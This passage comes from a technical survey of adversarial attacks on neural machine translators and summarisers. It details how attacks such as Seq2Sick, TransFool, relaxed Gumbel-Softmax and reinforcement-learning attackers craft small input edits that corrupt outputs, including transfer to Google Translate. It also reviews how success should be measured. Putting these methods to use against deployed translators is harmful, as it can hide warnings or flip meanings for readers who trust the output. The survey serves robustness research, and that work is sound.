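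Anyone who sees the input to a nonsense attack will know that something is wrong, but a person who sees only the translation reads a fluent threat and may blame its supposed author. Wallace and colleagues also worried about offensive output that embarrasses the company running the service.

Omissions and flips are the hardest to notice. A translation that ends after the first sentence looks complete, and 22°C is an ordinary temperature. An omission could hide a warning from the people who need it or a message from a moderator who relies on translations. Comparing the lengths of the source and the translation might reveal a large omission, but a flip keeps the length and almost every word the same. Ranking these attacks by how much they lower overlap scores nearly reverses the order, because the universal phrase scores near the bottom of the BLEU scale and a one-word flip scores close to the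 top.

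## How does an attack choose words while keeping the input close to the original?

Most of the losses described so far have a gradient with respect to the input's embeddings, so an attacker with white-box access can repeatedly move each embedding a little in the direction that improves the loss. But the resulting points almost never correspond to words, because a vocabulary of 30,000 words occupies only 30,000 points in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

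The simplest way to choose words is to finish the optimisation and then round each point to the nearest word. Suppose that embeddings have two dimensions, the original word is at (0, 0), and two other words are at (1, 0) and (0, 2). If the loss is lowest at (0.4, 0.9), the distances to the three words are 0.98, 1.08 and 1.17, so rounding brings back the original word and undoes the attack. Either of the other words might also have failed, because the loss could be very different that far from the optimum. Cheng and colleagues used rounding in their 100 failed attempts on Gigaword. They blame the number of dimensions, because even the nearest word can be far away when there are many.

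### Projection and the group lasso

Seq2Sick rounds after every step instead of once at the end. This rounding projects the input onto the set of real words, so the attacker computes each new gradient at a real sentence.

Projection can also stop the search from moving. If the nearest other word is 1.0 away and each step covers 0.3, projecting to the nearest word returns the embedding to its starting point. The sentence hasn't changed, so the next gradient is the same and the next step fails too. A step has to cover more than half the distance to another word to have any effect.

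The second part of Seq2Sick limits the number of words that change. If $\delta_i$ is the change to the embedding of word $i$, a common penalty is the sum of the squared lengths, $\sum_i \|\delta_i\|_2^2$. Its pull towards zero weakens as $\delta_i$ shrinks, so nearly every word keeps some small change, and many of them end up as different words. Cheng and colleagues use the group lasso instead:

$$R(\delta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \|\delta_i\|_2$$

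The lengths are no longer squared, so the penalty pushes $\delta_i$ toward zero with the same strength however small it is, and a change that contributes little to the attack shrinks all the way to zero. "Group" means that all the numbers in one word's embedding are treated as a unit, because resetting only some of them would still leave the embedding changed.

With step size $\eta$ and weight $\lambda_1$, the shrinkage rule is

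$$\delta_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} \left(1 - \dfrac{\eta\lambda_1}{\|\delta_i\|_2}\right)\delta_i & \text{if } \|\delta_i\|_2 > \eta\lambda_1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Let $\eta\lambda_1$ be 0.5. A change of (0.6, 0.8) has length 1.0, so shortening it by 0.5 gives (0.3, 0.4). A change of (0.24, 0.32) has length 0.4, which is less than 0.5, so it becomes (0, 0) and the original word is restored. The equivalent rule for the squared penalty divides every change by $1 + 2\eta\lambda_1$, which is 2 here. The first change again becomes (0.3, 0.4), but the second becomes (0.12, 0.16) and would never reach zero even if the attacker kept applying the rule.

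The third part penalises the distance from each altered embedding to the nearest real word. Cheng and colleagues call it gradient regularisation. With $\mathbb{W}$ for the set of real embeddings, the whole problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i} \|\delta_i\|_2 + \lambda_2 \sum_{i} \min_{w \in \mathbb{W}} \|x_i + \delta_i - w\|_2 \quad \text{with } x_i + \delta_i \in \mathbb{W}$$

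The last term is meant to keep the search out of regions that contain few words. It is zero for every solution that satisfies the constraint, so it can affect only how the search reaches a solution. Each iteration also starts from real words, where the term is already zero, so it isn't clear how much the term helps. Cheng and colleagues mention experiments on each of the three techniques but don't report the results.

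None of these terms measures whether the new words fit together. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and lower values usually mean more natural text. On DUC2003, the average perplexity was 102 for the clean inputs, 114 after the non-overlapping attack, 160 after the one-keyword attack and 352 after the two-keyword attack. Seq2Sick also measures closeness in the translator's or summariser's own embeddings, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that words with similar embeddings don't always have similar meanings.

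### Estimating a swap before making it

The search that Ebrahimi and colleagues use moves only between real texts, and the gradient serves to rank the possible moves. They apply it to characters, but the idea is easier to see with words. If $e_a$ is the embedding of the current word at position $i$ and $e_b$ is that of a candidate, the estimated effect of the swap on the loss $J$ is

$$J(x_{a \to b}) - J(x) \approx (e_b - e_a) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} J(x)$$

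This estimate assumes the loss changes linearly between the two words. Suppose the gradient at some position is (2, −1) and the current word is at (1, 1). A candidate at (2, 1) would raise the loss by an estimated 2, one at (1, 3) would lower it by 2, and one at (3, 0) would raise it by 5. An attacker who wants a high loss picks the third, but it is the furthest from the current word, and the linear assumption tends to be least reliable over long distances.

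The 0.61 correlation between estimated and true increases in loss, mentioned earlier, comes from a test in which Ebrahimi and colleagues changed one character in every word at once and added up the estimates. These edits affect one another, which adds error to the total, so the estimate for a single edit may be more accurate than 0.61 suggests.

An attacker can make several edits in three ways. A one-shot attack picks the best edit for each word from the same gradient, which is fast but ignores how the edits interact. A greedy attack makes the best single edit, computes a new gradient and repeats. Beam search keeps several partly edited texts at each step, and the number of forward and backward passes it needs is roughly the number of texts kept times the number of edits. Ebrahimi and colleagues rank these texts by their true loss so far plus the estimated change in loss from the next edit.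 This worked better than adding up the estimates along the whole path, presumably because errors in the estimates accumulate.

This search does not favour readable text. The misspellings that Ebrahimi and colleagues' attack introduces are easy to see, and Kalikman and colleagues point out that gradient search often produces nonsense when it replaces whole tokens without any reward for fluency. An attack can reduce this problem by considering only each word's nearest neighbours in the embedding space as replacements. Michel and colleagues' kNN attack does this, and later researchers often use it for comparison.

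### TransFool's objective

TransFool, the untargeted attack by Sadrizadeh and colleagues, goes back to projection but takes its idea of closeness from a language model. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Sim}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$$

with $\alpha = 20$ and $\beta = 1.8$. The first term is the average log-probability of the correct translation's tokens, so a low value means a bad translation. The second compares the original and altered sentences token by token:

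$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Sim}} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left(1 - \frac{v_i \cdot v'_i}{\|v_i\|\,\|v'_i\|}\right)$$

Here $v_i$ and $v'_i$ are the language model's embeddings of the original and new tokens at position $i$. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, so an unchanged token adds nothing and an unrelated one adds about 1. The third term measures fluency, as the average negative log-probability that the language model gives each new token after the tokens before it:

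$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(v'_i \mid v'_1, \ldots, v'_{i-1})$$

The gradient has to reach the translator's embeddings, but two of the three terms depend on the language model's embeddings. Sadrizadeh and colleagues therefore replaced the language model's embedding layer with one that converts the translator's embeddings into the language model's, and trained this layer and the language model together on Wikipedia text. The attacker can then compute all three terms from the translator's embeddings.

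Each iteration takes a gradient step and then finds, for every position, the real token whose language-model embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the result. If these tokens form a sentence that the search hasn't produced before, the next step starts from that sentence. Otherwise, it starts from the point that the gradient step reached. A step of 0.3 can be too short to change any word, but several steps in the same direction add up until the point is closer to another word. The search stops when the BLEU score of the translation is at most 40% of its original value, or after 500 iterations.

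Near zero, the similarity term acts as a squared penalty, although Sadrizadeh and colleagues say it limits the number of changed tokens in the same way as a lasso. For a small angle $\theta$ in radians, $1 - \cos\theta$ is about $\theta^2/2$, so the penalty is 0.005 at an angle of 0.1 and 0.02 at an angle of 0.2. A squared penalty leaves small changes everywhere, so the projection (rounding) step must be mostly responsible for limiting how many tokens change. This fits the report by Sadrizadeh and colleagues that every token moves in the gradient step and most return to the original in the projection.

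### TransFool's results

The TransFool paper tested its attack on two translators, Marian and mBART50, translating English sentences into French, German and Chinese. An attack succeeded if it reduced the translation's BLEU score by more than half. TransFool succeeded on 58% to 74% of sentences across the six combinations of translator and target language, compared with 27% to 39% for kNN and 24% to 36% for an untargeted version of Seq2Sick.

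The table gives more detail for Marian and French. Similarity is the cosine between two sentence embeddings from a separate model. In each pair of figures, the first is the average over all attempts and the second is the average over successes only.

| Attack | Success rate | Similarity | Perplexity | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFool | 69.4% | 0.85 / 0.83 | 182 / 230 | 13.9% / 15.3% |
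| kNN | 36.5% | 0.82 / 0.76 | 390 / 747 | 19.2% / 24.5% |
| Seq2Sick | 27.0% | 0.75 / 0.56 | 175 / 649 | 14.0% / 25.3% |

Averages over all attempts make Seq2Sick look much better than it is. Its average perplexity, 175, is the lowest of the three attacks, but only because most of its attempts failed and left fairly normal sentences. In its successful attempts, it changed a quarter of the tokens and the perplexity was 649. TransFool's successful attempts differ much less from its other attempts.

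The language model's embeddings account for part of TransFool's advantage. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues used the translator's embeddings instead, and adjusted the weights to keep the success rate about the same, similarity fell from 0.85 to 0.78. One test sentence describes Oregon as the most eager state, enlisting 5,000 drivers in the biggest experiment. The attack changed "Oregon" to "Quebec" when it used the language model's embeddings. With the translator's, it changed "Oregon" to "Custom", "5,000 drivers" to "Disk drivers" and "biggest experiment" to "editions Licensee".

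Even with the translator's embeddings, TransFool succeeded on 68% of sentences at a similarity of 0.78, compared with 27% at 0.75 for Seq2Sick, so the embeddings can't explain the gap in success rates. The remaining difference must come from something else, such as the loss, the handling of short steps or the way Sadrizadeh and colleagues adapted Seq2Sick, which was designed for other goals. The translator's beam size made little difference, with success rates between 68% and 70% for beams of one to six.

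In the black-box version, the attacker takes gradients from Marian and uses mBART50 only to check whether the attack has worked yet. The baseline is WSLS, a black-box attack that replaces words.

| Target language | TransFool, white-box | TransFool, black-box | Queries | WSLS, black-box | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 60.7% | 70.2% | 27 | 56.2% | 1,423 |
| German | 62.9% | 66.8% | 23 | 44.3% | 1,262 |
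| Chinese | 57.5% | 63.3% | 36 | 40.0% | 1,782 |

Oddly, TransFool had a higher success rate against mBART50 when it used another model's gradients (the black-box attack) than when it used mBART50's own (the white-box attack). But the black-box attack also made larger edits. For French, it changed 17.1% of the tokens, compared with 10.6% for the white-box attack, so heavier editing may explain its higher success rate.

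The attack also worked on Google Translate, with a success rate of 67.8% for French. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues used gradients from a French model to attack Google's German translations, it succeeded on 67.4% of sentences. They conclude that TransFool finds failures that different translators share. That may be true of some sentences, but the success criterion compares the new translation with a reference translation of the original sentence. Any translator that correctly renders "Quebec" loses some of its score because the reference contains "Oregon", and this loss would transfer perfectly between systems.

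In the human evaluation, two volunteers per survey rated sentences on a scale from 0 to 100. TransFool's sentences averaged 66.4 for fluency and 67.8 for similarity to the original, higher than those of both other attacks. Under the instructions given to the volunteers, a similarity of 67.8 means that two sentences are roughly equivalent but may differ in some details. The evaluation covered only 90 sentences, and Sadrizadeh and colleagues excluded from the averages those whose two ratings differed by 30 or more points.

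A further survey asked volunteers how well two French sentences translated TransFool's altered English: the model's output and the reference, which a translator had written for the original English. For successful attacks, the reference scored higher. This is better evidence of mistranslation than a fall in BLEU, because the volunteers judged the model's output against the sentence it had received. However, they agreed less than in the other surveys, with correlations of 0.40 for the reference translations and 0.65 for the model's.

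### Replacing words with probabilities

*A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models*, by the same research group, drops projection. The attacker optimises a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary for each position, then draws real words from these distributions.

The difficulty is that drawing a word at random has no gradient. The attack gets around this with the Gumbel-Softmax trick, which turns the random choice into a smooth formula. If $\pi_j$ is the probability of word $j$, the attacker draws a random number $g_j$ for every word from a fixed distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, and computes

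$$z_j = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_m \exp\big((\log \pi_m + g_m)/\tau\big)}$$

The input to the translator is then a blend of all the embeddings, in which word $j$ has weight $z_j$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the blend is to a single word. Suppose three words have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the random numbers are 0.1, 1.5 and −0.3. With $\tau = 1$, the weights are 0.44, 0.51 and 0.04. With $\tau = 0.1$, they are 0.19, 0.81 and practically zero. The second word gets the largest weight in this draw, but over many draws the first word gets it about 70% of the time, the second 20% and the third 10%.

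The random numbers keep the search from settling on a blend that no word resembles. At a low temperature, almost every draw is close to one real word, so a distribution can have a low average loss only if its most likely words work well. The blends still don't exactly match real words. The draws for different positions are also independent, so if "New York" and "Los Angeles" would both work, and the two words at each position are equally likely, half the samples will be "New Angeles" or "Los York".

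The attack draws 100 sentences and keeps the one whose translation has the lowest BLEU score. Its objective contains only the adversarial loss and a similarity term. The similarity term uses the cosine similarity between word embeddings that depend on the surrounding words, and it gives rare words more weight than common ones. The table covers 1,000 English sentences for each translator and target language.

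| Translator and language | Success rate | Similarity | Perplexity | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marian, French | 71.8% | 0.85 | 229 | 12.2% |
| Marian, German | 72.6% | 0.85 | 214 | 12.9% |
| mBART50, French | 65.2% | 0.87 | 202 | 8.9% |
| mBART50, German | 66.5% | 0.85 | 250 | 9.5% |

These success rates are two to five percentage points higher than TransFool's, with slightly fewer changes. The test sentences were different, but kNN and Seq2Sick scored about the same on both sets, so this probably doesn't make the comparison unfair. However, the relaxed attack keeps the most damaging of 100 candidates without checking their similarity again, which makes the comparison less fair. Its perplexity was higher than TransFool's in all four cases, as expected, because it has no fluency term.

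The relaxed attack has a clearer advantage in speed. For Marian and French, it took about 7.7 seconds per sentence, including the 100 samples, compared with 26.5 for TransFool and 38.9 for Seq2Sick, though kNN took only 1.5. An attacker can also optimise the distributions on Marian and try the samples on mBART50. This black-box attack succeeded on 66.3% of sentences for French and 62.1% for German, close to the white-box rates.

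Changing a single word can be enough for an attack to work, as one of the printed examples shows. In a sentence about a "Migration and Integration working group", the attack replaced "group" with "Players". The translation model then left the whole phrase in English, capitalized and in quotation marks, probably because it treated the phrase as a name.

### More similar, less successful

In both attacks, the weight $\alpha$ on the similarity term corresponds to $\lambda$ in the general objective, so raising it makes the altered sentences more similar to the originals and lowers the success rate. The relaxed attack used $\alpha = 45$ for Marian and 120 for mBART50. Because a researcher can always get a higher success rate by lowering $\alpha$, comparing two attacks by success rate is meaningful only if their altered sentences are about equally similar to the originals.

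The success rate also depends on how large a drop in BLEU counts as success. With $\alpha = 45$, the relaxed attack lowered BLEU by more than 30% for over nine in ten sentences, but by more than half for only about seven in ten.

TransFool's fluency weight, $\beta$, has the opposite effect. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues raised it, the attack succeeded more often and similarity fell. This is partly because a larger $\beta$ reduces the similarity term's relative weight. The fluency term also doesn't depend on the original sentence, so it favours replacing an unusual word with a more predictable one even if the meaning changes. A language model that fits the text better seems to limit the attack's success. When the model was trained further on text from the translation dataset, the success rate fell from 69.5% to 61.1% and perplexity from 177 to 152.

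Similarity values depend on the measure. On the same TransFool sentences, BERTScore averaged 0.95, a second measure 0.85, and a third 0.65. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore be lenient with BERTScore but very strict with the third measure.

### Learning to edit from rewards

An attacker can also learn which edits work by trial and error. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, trained an agent, a small neural network that goes through a sentence from left to right and decides at each token whether to replace it. The replacement comes from a list of up to 12 tokens with similar embeddings. At the end of the sentence, the agent receives a reward equal to the relative fall in BLEU:

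$$r_d = \frac{\text{BLEU}(y) - \text{BLEU}(y')}{\text{BLEU}(y)}$$

where $y$ is the original translation and $y'$ the new one. BLEU itself has no gradient, but a reward doesn't need one. The method still isn't entirely black-box, since the lists of replacements come from the translator's own embeddings.

Instead of a similarity term, the attack uses a second network, the discriminator, which receives each altered sentence with the correct translation of the original and classifies whether the two still match. The agent receives a small reward at every step while the discriminator accepts the sentence. If the discriminator rejects every sentence in the batch, the round ends with a penalty. The two networks take turns training until the discriminator does little better than guessing. The discriminator's negative examples are all sentences that the agent has altered, including any that kept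 their meaning, so it learns to detect editing as much as changes in meaning.

Human raters nevertheless gave the agent's sentences between 3.7 and 4.0 out of 5 for preserving meaning. Against a word-level Chinese-to-English translator, the agent and gradient search lowered BLEU by similar amounts, from 41.2 to 33.7 and 33.5 respectively, but the agent's sentences scored higher for meaning, 3.73 compared with 3.23. The agent had no such advantage against a translator that reads word pieces, where both methods lowered BLEU from 44.1 to 35.5 and gradient search scored slightly higher for meaning, 3.88 compared with 3.79.

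The agent's main advantage is that it produces many examples quickly. Training took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, but after that the agent needs neither gradients nor reference translations. It also finds edits that a person would consider harmless. In a sentence about electing the seventh president of France's Fifth Republic, it made a few small changes, such as writing the Chinese numerals for five and seven as digits. In the resulting translation, voters were electing "five presidents of France and seven presidents of the republic". Gradient search changed the number of candidates in the same sentence from 16 to 6 and replaced the president with a foreign minister, so the correct translation changed too.

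### Edits proposed by a language model

An attacker can have a language model suggest replacement words, instead of choosing a replacement and then measuring its fluency. As Sadrizadeh and colleagues describe it, the 2019 attack in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs* picks words at random, gets candidates for each from a language model, and uses the translator's gradient to choose among them. BESA, a 2021 attack that Kalikman and colleagues discuss, uses a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. BESA sometimes accepts a worse edit so that the search doesn't get stuck.

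Words that fit the same gap can have opposite meanings. "The patient's condition is stable" and "the patient's condition is critical" are equally fluent. An attack that takes its candidate words from a language model therefore needs a similarity check.

Recent attacks differ mainly in how much they let the model rewrite. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) compares several attacks on language models that review scientific papers. Two attacks that replace single words, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, changed 8% and 14% of the characters, with BERTScores of 0.99 and 0.98 between the original and altered texts. An attack that rewrote whole sentences in another style had a modification rate of more than 130% and a BERTScore of 0.86.

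*RL-ATTACK* (2026) trains a language model with reinforcement learning to suggest individual replacement tokens. During training, the model fills randomly chosen positions, so it learns replacements that work anywhere in a text. The reward combines the effect on the target's confidence in the right answer with a similarity score, again balanced by a weight $\alpha$. The target is a classifier. A translation task has no single right answer, so attacking a translator would require a reward that uses one of the losses or quality scores designed for generated text.

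Zogaj and colleagues trained a language model that rewrites the whole input. Their experience suggests that a similarity term can be too fine-grained. They first used a reward that kept rising as the rewrite got closer to the original, but the model made only minimal edits and fell into repetitive phrases sooner. They replaced that reward with a threshold, which gives +0.5 if the cosine similarity is at least 0.70 and −0.5 if it is lower.

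The model can make up for missing a threshold like this by damaging the translation more. The similarity reward has a weight of 0.8, so a rewrite that falls below 0.70 loses 0.8 points in total. The main reward is five times the fall in predicted translation quality, so a further fall of 0.16 offsets the loss. The best model's average fall is about 0.16, so a rewrite that abandons the original meaning gets as much total reward as a typical one if it lowers predicted quality by about twice as much.

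## When does a successful attack show a real fault in the model?

An attack can succeed against a translation model that makes no mistake. Michel and colleagues give the example of an edit that turns "he's very adversarial" into "he's very friendly". A correct translation of the edited sentence no longer matches the reference, which translates the original sentence. The score therefore falls, and an evaluator who checks only the score counts the attack as a success.

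They therefore propose that an attack should preserve the meaning of the input and destroy the meaning of the output. A good translator should give equivalent translations of equivalent sentences, so an edit that meets both conditions shows a fault. No program can measure meaning exactly, so researchers have tried several substitutes, each of which misjudges some attacks.

### Adding up the two sides

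Let $x$ be the clean input, $x'$ the adversarial input, $y$ the reference translation and $f$ the translator. A function $s$ gives the similarity of two texts on a scale from 0 to 1. Michel and colleagues measure the damage to the output as the relative decrease in its similarity to the reference, and count any increase as zero:

$$d = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{s(y, f(x)) - s(y, f(x'))}{s(y, f(x))}\right\}$$

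A relative figure makes languages easier to compare. A fall from 0.60 to 0.45 and one from 0.40 to 0.30 both count as 25%. They recommend reporting $d$ alongside the similarity of the two inputs, and adding the two if a single number is necessary:

$$S = s(x, x') + d$$

The attack succeeds if $S > 1$, or equivalently $d > 1 - s(x, x')$, which means the output must lose more than the input did. Changing nothing gives $S = 1 + 0$, and substituting an unrelated sentence gives about $0 + 1$, so neither succeeds.

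In one example, the attack misspelled three words of the French sentence "Ils le réinvestissent directement en engageant plus de procès" as "Ilss", "dierctement" and "engagaent". A French reader would still understand the sentence. The model's translation went from "They direct it directly by engaging more cases", which was already poor, to "de plus." The input similarity is 0.81 and the relative decrease is 0.84, for a total of 1.65.

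The sentence about July 1969, whose translation lost the month, counts as a failed attack with a total of 0.54 + 0 = 0.54. The 0.54 is as misleading as the zero because it depends more on the sentence's length than on its meaning. Two misspellings change a large share of the character sequences in a four-word sentence, but "Jiullet 1969" is still easy to read.

### How well the scores match human judgment

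Michel and colleagues asked people to rate pairs of sentences from 0 (completely different, or meaningless) to 5 (the same meaning, and both well formed). Each of the 900 French pairs contained an original input and an altered one, with 300 pairs from each of three attacks: unrestricted word replacement; kNN, which can replace a word only with one of its ten nearest neighbours in the model's embeddings; and CharSwap, which swaps letters inside a word. Each of the 1,200 English pairs contained a reference translation and the model's output, which came from an altered input in 900 pairs and a clean input in 300. Two people rated each pair, and a third settled any disagreement.

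The table shows how strongly three automatic scores correlated with these ratings. METEOR is a word-matching score that also accepts synonyms and words with the same stem.

| Language | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French (inputs) | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| English (outputs) | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

chrF did best in both languages, though its lead over METEOR in English is too small to be reliable. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation in the ratings that chrF accounts for, which is only about a third in French and a quarter in English. In his thesis, Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift*, points out that chrF doesn't merely count edits, since it also correlates with the ratings among sentences with the same number of edits.

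With chrF as the measure and three words changed per sentence, CharSwap was the only attack that passed the threshold on all twelve models, with average totals between 1.03 and 1.10. Unrestricted replacement ranged from 0.93 to 1.01 and passed on one model, while kNN ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. kNN scored lower than unrestricted replacement on ten of the twelve models because it raised similarity by less than it reduced the damage to the output. A word's neighbours are often not synonyms. In "Pourquoi faire cela ?" (why do this?), for example, kNN replaced "pourquoi" with "interrogez" (interrogate).

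However, chrF scores on the French inputs correlated less with human judgments for CharSwap (0.38) than for kNN (0.61) or unrestricted replacement (0.60). A misspelled word keeps most of its characters, so chrF may score CharSwap inputs too highly. Michel and colleagues acknowledge that in Czech and German, though not in French, the kNN inputs have higher METEOR similarity to the originals than the CharSwap inputs do. With totals this close to 1, another measure could change the result.

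Most CharSwap inputs probably still keep their meaning, because people read words with swapped letters fairly easily. Of the French pairs that the raters gave a 4 or 5, 90% had a chrF above 0.78, and the CharSwap inputs averaged 0.83 to 0.88. These inputs mainly reveal a weakness with spelling. CharSwap uses only misspellings outside the model's vocabulary, so a word-level model receives an unknown-word marker in place of the word. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, object that a spell checker can easily correct such edits.

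chrF can also make the opposite mistake. Michel mentions later attacks that substitute characters with a different encoding to make the edits indistinguishable. A reader sees the same sentence, but chrF compares the underlying characters and counts them as changed.

### Dividing instead of adding

Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Gain*, divide the change in the output by the change in the input:

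$$\text{gain} = \frac{D_{\text{out}}(f(x), f(x'))}{D_{\text{in}}(x, x')}$$

where $D_{\text{out}}$ and $D_{\text{in}}$ are distances between texts. The threshold $S > 1$ is closely related, because it is the same as $d / (1 - s(x, x')) > 1$. Henderson and colleagues take their threshold from ordinary data instead. They pair up unrelated news sentences and calculate the same ratio for the sentences and their summaries. The average was 2.17, so a much higher gain suggests that the model made an error. When they ran Seq2Sick on a summariser, the average gain was 134.6.

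That average may depend on a few extreme cases, because a ratio becomes very large when its denominator is close to zero. In one example, the attack replaced "hamas-led" with "gaza-israel" in a sentence about the Palestinian government. Henderson and colleagues measured the distance between the inputs with sentence embeddings and got 0.00, while the distance between the summaries was 0.46. They add 0.0001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the gain is almost 4,700. One such case among a hundred would add about 47 to the average.

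The example also shows that the distance between embeddings can be small even after an important change. In another example, the attack replaced seven words of a sentence about Olympic handball with "beef", and the distance was only 0.15.

### Edits to the target word's own source

When an attack targets a single word, an evaluator can check whether the attacker edited the part of the input that the word came from, which is a more specific test than overall similarity. One of the Seq2Sick examples described earlier added "dog" to the English to get "Hund" in the German, and Henderson and colleagues found another in the same paper. The original sentence was "A toddler is cooking with another person", and the keywords were again "Hund sitzt" (dog sits). The attack changed the sentence to "A dog is sit with another" followed by an unknown word, and the German output also described a dog sitting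 with another unknown thing.

Wu and colleagues measured how often attacks are invalid, using 1,418 English news sentences and a Transformer that translates into Chinese. They looked up each target word in a bilingual dictionary. By their test, a keyword attack is invalid if the altered input contains an English translation of the target word and the original didn't. A removal attack is invalid if the original contained a translation of the target word and the altered input doesn't.

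Targeted Flips is the flip attack that Wallace and colleagues used on commercial translators. TextFooler is a word-replacement attack designed for classifiers. The random attack replaces 30% of the tokens. The last column is the success rate multiplied by the share of successes that passed the dictionary test.

| Attack | Goal | Success rate | Invalid successes | Valid successes per 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
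| Seq2Sick | Insert a word | 59.2% | 44.2% | 33 |
| TextFooler | Insert a word | 0.9% | 25.0% | 0.6 |
| Targeted Flips | Remove a word | 45.6% | 67.7% | 15 |
| TextFooler | Remove a word | 84.6% | 60.8% | 33 |
| Random replacement | Remove a word | 53.9% | 64.1% | 19 |

Random replacement produced more valid removals than Targeted Flips, although it probably changed far more of each sentence. Targeted Flips had a high failure rate when Wu and colleagues checked whether the attacker had deleted the English word behind the old translation. Wallace and colleagues had barred the attacker from adding the English word for the new target or its synonyms, but that rule doesn't prevent such deletions.

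The dictionary test can accept invalid attacks and reject valid ones. It misses related words, such as the "detectives" that Seq2Sick added to a text to get "police" into the summary. A dictionary is unlikely to list "detective" as a translation of "police", so this edit would probably pass as valid. If an attack replaces "physician" with "doctor" and the translator leaves the doctor out, the translator has made a real mistake, but the test would reject this case if the dictionary entry for the Chinese word didn't include "doctor". The 44% and 68% are therefore estimates, not lower or upper limits.

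Cheng and colleagues tried to show that Seq2Sick's inputs keep their meaning by running a sentiment classifier on them. The predicted sentiment changed in only 2.2% of cases. This is weak evidence, because most news sentences and image descriptions are fairly neutral, and an edit can change who did what without making the sentence positive or negative, as in the toddler and dog example. Perplexity doesn't measure meaning either, but it more than tripled when the attack had to insert two keywords, which suggests that many of those inputs no longer read like normal sentences.

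### Keeping the target word in place

Wu and colleagues propose a stricter kind of removal attack. The attacker chooses a word in the input and may edit only the other words. The attack succeeds if none of the chosen word's dictionary translations appear in the output. Since the word is still in the input, its translation should normally be in the output too. The altered sentence must also be fluent and meaningful, because a word may have no correct translation in a sentence that makes no sense.

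This setting requires only a dictionary, not reference translations. It also doesn't count an attack as successful if the translator just switches to another correct translation. For example, the Chinese for "working" can be "工作" (doing a job) or "作用" (having an effect), depending on the sentence.

Their attack, TWGA, combines the removal loss given earlier with the Gumbel-Softmax trick. It minimises

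$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k} L_{\text{removal}} + \lambda_1 L_{\rightarrow} + \lambda_2 L_{\leftarrow}\right]$$

where $k$ is the number of dictionary translations and the average is over the random numbers in the trick. $L_{\rightarrow}$ and $L_{\leftarrow}$ are the negative log-probabilities that two language models give the altered sentence. One reads from left to right and the other from right to left, so a replacement has to fit the words on both sides. The attacker keeps the target word's own tokens fixed and draws up to 100 candidate sentences until one works.

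The attack's objective has no term for similarity to the original sentence. It doesn't need one, because the attack tests only the translation of the target word, and the rest of the sentence may change as long as it makes sense.

The next table shows the results on news sentences. Wu and colleagues tested only words that the model had translated correctly in the clean sentence. The edit column gives the number of changes divided by the sentence's length. For the last column, people rated altered versions of 100 sentences on which all four optimised attacks had succeeded against the Transformer.

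| Attack | Success, LSTM | Success, Transformer | Edits, Transformer | Inputs rated meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWGA | 82.8% | 72.9% | 12.2% | 34% |
| Seq2Sick | 57.7% | 47.2% | 14.6% | 21% |
| TextFooler | 45.1% | 32.8% | 7.8% | 30% |
| Targeted Flips | 33.9% | 34.5% | 6.9% | 26% |
| Random replacement | 14.9% | 10.6% | 32.1% | not rated |

On the Transformer, the success rate of random replacement fell from 53.9% in the old removal setting to 10.6% in the new one, and TextFooler's fell from 84.6% to 32.8%. The two settings use different test items, but much of the earlier success came from editing the target word itself.

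The comparison between TWGA and Seq2Sick is somewhat unfair. Wu and colleagues turned Seq2Sick into a removal attack by reversing the sign of its keyword loss, but the reversed loss gives little guidance on the words that are hardest to remove, for the reason explained earlier. They also considered a hinge loss more suitable than cross-entropy, so they left out the cross-entropy attack by Sadrizadeh and colleagues, which doesn't have this problem.

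The ratings of the inputs are a bigger problem. Human raters judged 6% of TWGA's inputs meaningless, the figure Wu and colleagues emphasise, and another 60% mediocre, but the setting requires sentences that are fluent and meaningful. If only the top rating counts, about a third of the successes qualify, and the success rate falls from 72.9% to roughly 25%. This estimate is crude because the rated inputs came from sentences on which every attack succeeded, and those may be easier than most to attack with small edits.

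TWGA's success rate also fell on a larger and more varied test. On 53,834 target words in web text, it succeeded against the Transformer 57.9% of the time, compared with 42.4% for Seq2Sick and 8.2% for random replacement. The sentences averaged 23 words instead of 36, so the attacker had fewer words to edit around the target.

Even when the target word stays in place, the words around it can change its meaning. "Run" needs one translation in "a run in the park" and another in "a run in her stockings". If the dictionary lists only the first translation, a correct translation of the second phrase counts as a successful attack. If it lists both, the translator can use the wrong one and the test won't detect it.

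### Translating the output back

Some edits to the input should change the output. In October 2020, Google correctly translated "John Biden just win the election" into Chinese. When someone changed "win" to "lost", Google gave the same translation, which was now wrong. Zhang and colleagues use this case to argue that attacks should not have to preserve meaning, because that requirement would exclude a serious error.

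Scoring a translation against the original reference can be badly misleading when an attack changes the meaning of the source sentence. In a Chinese sentence about technology promoting development in Asia, Europe and America, an attack replaced "high and new technologies" with a word for high-level leadership. The model translated the new sentence well, but the BLEU score against the original reference fell from 39.2 to 2.9.

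Their solution is a round trip. A second model, $g$, translates the output back into the source language, and the evaluator compares the result with the sentence that went in. The effect of the attack is

$$E = s\big(x, g(f(x))\big) - s\big(x', g(f(x'))\big)$$

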